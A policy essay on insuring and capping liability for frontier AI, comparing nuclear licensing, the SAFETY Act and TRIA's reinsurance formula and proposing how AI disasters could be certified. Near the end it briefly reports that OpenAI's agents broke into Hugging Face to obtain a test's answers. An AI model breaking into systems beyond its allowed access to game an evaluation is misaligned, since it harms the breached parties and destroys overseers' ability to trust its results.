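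The biggest difference between nuclear power and frontier AI is that no one can run a commercial reactor without a licence from the NRC, which requires insurance as a condition. Faure and Vanden Borre argue that safety regulation plays the crucial role in preventing nuclear accidents and that liability complements it. No American agency licenses frontier models, and even under the FRONTIER Act a developer would not need permission to release one. Capping developers' liability under those conditions would weaken one source of safety without a strong regulator to make up for it.

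Congress also had more bargaining power in the 1950s. Electricity companies would not build reactors without protection, so the government could ask for compulsory insurance and strict liability in return. AI developers already release models without that protection. They might want it after a few large court awards, but until then Congress would probably have to impose insurance rather than offer protection in exchange for it.

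### What executives and officials have said

In a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, published in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected the government to end up as AI's insurer of last resort, simply because the industry would be so large. He did not expect the government to write policies as it does for nuclear power.

The same week, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might backstop the financing of AI infrastructure, then took back the word "backstop". Altman said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for AI, since other companies would replace any developer that failed. That argument was about developers losing their investors' money. It does not settle who would compensate the public after an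 accident, since replacing the developer would not pay the victims.

The administration does not seem to have answered that question. CSIS found in summer 2026 that the US government had no stated position even on whether insurers should offer more or less AI cover, while the Chinese government was organising its ministries to expand it. Staff of OpenAI and Anthropic helped write *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which includes a government backstop among the possible solutions it surveys. The report says that authorship does not imply an employer's endorsement, so it is not evidence of either company's position.

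That report argues that a government cannot credibly promise not to help after a disaster. If so, developers already get some of the benefit of a backstop for free. A formal scheme would let the state demand premiums, security measures and access for inspectors before anything went wrong. The state could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of frontier models, which no private evaluator could produce. However, legislators might create the backstop without imposing the conditions. Trout, who favours a backstop, warns that a badly designed one would create severe moral hazard.

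## Terrorism law: government certification and government reinsurance

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and makers of security equipment feared ruinous lawsuits if their products failed to stop the next attack. In November 2002, Congress passed a law to address each problem. The SAFETY Act limits the liability of a seller of an anti-terrorism product if the government has approved the product and the seller carries insurance. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) commits the government to sharing insurers' losses after a large attack.

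### What the SAFETY Act gives a seller

The Department of Homeland Security's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006) describe two main levels of approval, Designation and Certification. For a Designation, the department considers, among other things, how well the product works, how much the seller might owe after an attack, and whether the seller would refuse to sell the product without liability protection. A product can fall short on some of these criteria and still get approval.

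The seller of a designated product must carry liability insurance, and its total liability for an attack cannot exceed the amount of insurance the department requires. The seller owes no punitive damages. Under the U.S. Congress' *Title 6—Domestic Security § 442*, it pays for pain and suffering only in proportion to its share of the blame, and only to victims with a physical injury. The court also subtracts from the award whatever a victim can collect from other sources, such as health insurance.

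To certify a product, the department examines its design more closely and decides whether it will perform as intended, match the seller's specifications and be safe to use. Certification gives the seller a rebuttable presumption that the government contractor defence applies. Courts created that defence for companies that built equipment to the government's specifications, but the SAFETY Act extends it to certified products that the government neither designed nor bought. The defence defeats claims over a faulty design or a missing warning. A victim can overcome the presumption only by proving that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when giving information to the department.

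The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* describes a ruling that lets negligence suits proceed over a military contractor's work in a combat zone. The ruling may not help victims under the SAFETY Act, because Homeland Security thinks Congress adopted the government contractor defence as it stood in 2002.

### A cap that depends on what insurers will sell

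The department sets the required amount of insurance separately for each product. It cannot require more coverage than insurers around the world will sell at a price that does not "unreasonably distort" the product's price. If a seller lets its policy lapse, the cap stays the same and the seller must pay up to that amount itself.

This rule would work badly for frontier AI. The table applies the SAFETY Act's rules to a developer whose model causes $2 billion of harm and which has $300 million of insurance, the amount OpenAI reportedly has. It assumes that the developer could pay in full if the Act did not apply.

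| Rule (millions of dollars) | Developer and its insurer pay | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | 2,000 | 0 |
| Designation | 300 | 1,700 |
| Certification | 0 | 2,000 |
| Certification obtained by fraud | 300 | 1,700 |

The result in the last row follows because proof of fraud removes the contractor defence but apparently leaves the Designation and its cap in place. A developer that insurers considered too dangerous to cover might owe even less, because the department could not require insurance that nobody sells.

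### Who pays if the government approves a bad product?

Victims can sue only the seller. The current rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Litigation management*, bars suits against buyers, suppliers, contractors "or any other person or entity". Homeland Security reasons that these defendants would pass the claims back to the seller, which would defeat the purpose of the cap. Congress channelled liability for reactor accidents to reactor operators for similar reasons.

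This rule also protects auditors. The Department of Homeland Security's *Regulations To Support Anti-Terrorism By Fostering Effective Technologies* (2003), an earlier version of the current regulations, expressly counted independent laboratories that test a product's safety among the seller's contractors. So a laboratory that carelessly passed a faulty bomb detector would owe the victims nothing.

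The department that approved the detector would not pay them either. The act makes it responsible for the review but not liable for mistakes, and a suit over a careless approval would probably fail for the same reason as the suit over the aircraft in *Varig Airlines*. An older law separately lets the government promise to indemnify a contractor at taxpayers' expense. Homeland Security expects the SAFETY Act to make such promises less necessary.

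The SAFETY Act is the closest existing model for a rule that limits a developer's liability if it passes a review and carries insurance. It avoids one weakness of the private verifiers in the first version of California's SB 813, because a seller cannot choose a more lenient reviewer. But the argument for capping liability is much weaker for AI, because a frontier model can itself be the danger. A bomb detector is meant to reduce a danger that someone else creates, so encouraging companies to sell more of them should make people safer.

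AI models also change faster than fences and detectors. The 2003 rules ended a Designation automatically if the seller changed the product in a way that could significantly reduce its safety. Companies objected that a victim's lawyer could use a routine change to strip them of protection, and the department dropped automatic termination in 2006. Some approvals from 2026 last until 2034. An approval of a frontier model would have to end much sooner, and any significant retraining should require a new review.

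### Approvals, and one attempt to use the protection

The programme started slowly. The Department of Homeland Security approved six technologies by February 2005, then 68 more by June 2006. The Federal Bar Association (2008) still called the programme's record "uneven at best". Approvals are now routine. The department's *Approved Technologies* lists ten between 24 July and 28 September 2026, including an anthrax detector for mailrooms, a security fence and the security programmes of two stadiums.

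One of the ten is a consulting service that reviews other organisations' physical security. The rules cover software and services such as threat assessments, so an evaluator that tests whether AI models could help terrorists might itself qualify for this protection. A developer might also seek it for a filter that blocks requests about biological weapons. A general-purpose model probably would not qualify, since its developer did not build it to prevent terrorism. The protection would not affect suits over accidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

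Nobody had tested the protections in court by 2015, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015). The first attempt to do so followed the mass shooting at a Las Vegas music festival in October 2017. MGM Resorts owned the hotel the gunman fired from, and for the festival it had hired a security company that held a SAFETY Act certification. More than 2,500 people sued MGM or threatened to, according to The Conversation's *MGM is suing the victims of the worst mass shooting*. In 2018 MGM sued the victims, asking federal courts to declare that the security company's certification protected MGM as its customer.

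But Homeland Security had not designated the shooting an act of terrorism. ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law* quotes Brian Finch, a lawyer who called this "the first test of the SAFETY Act" and thought MGM was wrong. MGM later settled with the victims for up to $800 million, mostly paid by its insurers, so the courts never decided how far the protection extends. If MGM had won, one contractor's certificate would have blocked claims worth hundreds of millions of dollars against a company the government had never reviewed.

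### How the government shares insurers' losses

Before 2001, American insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies without charging extra, much as many policies now cover AI losses without mentioning them. The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $60 billion in today's money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). Insurers then withdrew the cover, which raised fears of harm to the wider economy, because lenders often want to see insurance before they lend.

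TRIA requires insurers to offer commercial customers terrorism cover, though customers can decline it. In return, the government promises to reimburse part of the insurers' losses and charges them nothing in advance. The steps after an attack are:

1. The Treasury Secretary certifies the attack as terrorism. It must have caused more than $5 million of insured losses.
2. The government starts to share losses once the industry's terrorism losses for the year pass $200 million.
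3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its yearly premiums in the types of insurance the act covers.
4. The government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above the deductible.
5. If insured losses pass $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible pays for the excess. Policyholders bear it.

If $P$ is the insurer's premiums and $L$ its losses, the government pays

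$$0.8 \times (L - 0.2P).$$

An insurer with $5 billion in premiums and $6 billion in losses has a deductible of $1 billion. The government pays 80 percent of the remaining $5 billion, which is $4 billion, and the insurer pays $2 billion in total.

The government then has to get some or all of its money back through a surcharge on commercial insurance premiums across the industry. The compulsory part is

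$$1.4 \times (R - I),$$

where $I$ is what insurers paid themselves and $R$ is the smaller of total insured losses and a threshold, about $53.3 billion for 2025. If the $6 billion loss were the only one, the government would collect 1.4 times $4 billion, or $5.6 billion. That is more than it paid out, and equals about 1.7 percent of one year's premiums in the covered types of insurance.

After a very large attack, taxpayers would do much worse. Suppose insured losses reach $100 billion, of which insurers pay $40 billion and the government $60 billion. The compulsory surcharge raises only 1.4 times $13.3 billion, or about $18.6 billion. The Treasury may add surcharges of up to 3 percent to recover the rest, but it does not have to.

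### Would TRIA's formula suit AI?

A backstop on these terms could weaken the main argument for using insurers as auditors. In the earlier example, an insurer with a $500 million policy would save $250,000 a year by paying for $200,000 of extra tests. Suppose this insurer is an AI specialist with only $100 million in premiums. Its deductible would be $20 million, and the government would pay $384 million of a $500 million claim, leaving the insurer to pay $116 million. The tests would then save the insurer only $58,000 a year, so it would no longer pay for them.

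A general insurer with $2.5 billion in eligible premiums would have a deductible of $500 million and keep its full incentive. The formula would therefore weaken incentives most for the specialists, the insurers best able to inspect a developer. The surcharge would not fix this, because it falls on the whole industry. An AI backstop should instead set the deductible as a share of the policy's limit, or charge the insurer a premium that reflects the developer's risk.

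Congress has shown little interest in charging for the terrorism backstop. Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* reports that a House committee voted 49 to 2 against an amendment that would have cut the federal share to 70 percent and ordered a study of an annual fee. The Treasury estimates that insurers collected $73.2 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025. The government has never certified an attack or paid anything under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act.

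Congress meant the programme to last three years, while insurers learned to cover terrorism without government support. Congress has since renewed it four times, and it now runs to the end of 2027. In September, the Senate voted to extend it to 2034 (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). The House had passed a different seven-year extension in June, and the Senate's bill was listed for a House vote on 8 December (Newsroom America, *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings*, 2026). A temporary backstop for AI would probably also outlast its original term.

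### Practising for a disaster

In an essay for AI Frontiers, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying another part of the terrorism programme, the yearly exercise in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. Participation has been compulsory since 2017, except for insurers with less than $10 million in relevant premiums, and at least 90 percent respond.

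In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over several data centres in Virginia. At about the same time, malware shuts down a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and tells them to assume that cloud service returns within a week. Each insurer estimates its total losses, whether they would exceed its deductible, and how much the government would have to pay. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced total losses of more than $240 billion, well over twice TRIA's yearly limit on insured losses.

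Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and they argue that imagining disasters in detail also helps people find ways to prevent them. Lloyd's of London runs scenario exercises too, but with fewer participants. It had 57 firms in 2023, compared with a federal estimate of more than 700 companies in the Treasury's exercise in 2017.

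Insurers could learn much about their exposure before any disaster. Suppose the Treasury asked them to assume that one widely used model corrupts patient records at every hospital that relies on it. Each insurer would have to find out which of its customers use the model and how much it would owe them all at once. Its lawyers would have to decide whether each policy covers damage caused by an AI agent. The Treasury would see which losses nobody covers. CSIS wants the government to collect this information before it designs a backstop.

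Insurers cannot use the exercise to estimate how likely the disaster is. For the invented model, it might produce the $2 billion loss but not the 0.1 percent probability, and an insurer needs both to set a premium. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. That seems doubtful, because insurers take the scenario as given and only estimate its cost. Evaluators such as METR could help by judging which scenarios current models make possible.

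The essay also credits the programme with strengthening the market for terrorism insurance. The backstop is a more likely cause than the exercise itself, which can have contributed little because it began in 2016, long after terrorism cover had become widely available.

Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI disaster could be global and set off others, which a scenario about a few buildings in Virginia does not capture. The Treasury could start small, with a scenario in which terrorists use a frontier model to attack hospitals. That would probably fit within its existing powers, whereas a scenario about an accident might need a new law.

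### Who would certify an AI catastrophe?

Both 2002 laws apply only after an official decides that an event was terrorism. The Secretary of Homeland Security makes this decision under the SAFETY Act and cannot delegate it, while the Treasury Secretary makes it under TRIA. TRIA requires an intention to coerce the public or influence the government, but Homeland Security's 2003 definition requires only an unlawful act that uses methods meant to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. A shooting without a political motive might therefore trigger the SAFETY Act's cap on a seller's liability but not TRIA's federal payments to insurers.

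If an AI law includes both a liability cap and a backstop, a single decision should trigger both. Otherwise, victims could lose their claims against the developer without gaining access to public money.

TRIA's definition of terrorism would exclude most AI accidents. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in a study summarised by Hermann that even a deliberate cyberattack might not qualify. The attack may not be violent or dangerous enough, the attackers' motive may be unclear, or the damage may fall outside the places the act covers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test, so that incident would clearly fail the motive requirement. The office suggested that any federal response to cyberterrorism might need its own programme with clearer triggers, and the same is true for AI accidents.

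The choice of official matters because certification costs the government money and can embarrass it. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary for AI Security would have the right expertise, but would also have licensed the verifiers who missed the problem. Certification would embarrass a Treasury Secretary less, but he or she might hesitate to commit billions of dollars. An independent investigator, like the board that investigates American plane crashes, could establish what happened and leave an official to apply the legal test.

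Investigators will need the developer's records. In July 2026, OpenAI took eight days after the end of the Hugging Face break-in to announce that its models were responsible, even though it was cooperating. If criminals had run a stolen or freely downloadable model on their own computers, there might have been no records to examine, and the dispute over causation could have dragged on.

TRIA protects policyholders from some of this delay, because insurers pay claims first and seek reimbursement afterwards. In the $6 billion example, waiting a year for $4 billion would cost the insurer $200 million at 5 percent interest. The specialist would have to find $384 million, nearly four times its yearly premiums, and could go bankrupt before it was reimbursed. If a policy covered only certified events, the customer would have to wait as well.

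The *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026*, which the House passed in June, would require the Treasury to announce a review within 30 days of starting it and normally finish within 90 days of the announcement. If the Treasury lacked information, it could extend the review until a year after the damage. If it missed the deadline, it could no longer certify the attack. The bill sets no deadline for starting a review, and the Senate's version sets no deadlines at all.

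A strict deadline would be risky for AI, because tracing a disaster to a model may take more than a year, and insurers would then lose their reimbursement through no fault of their own. A better rule would let the official certify an event provisionally, and advance money to insurers, once the evidence shows that an AI system probably played a substantial part. The courts could then take as long as they needed to decide whether the developer, its auditor or someone else had been careless, and the government could recover its money from whoever was responsible.
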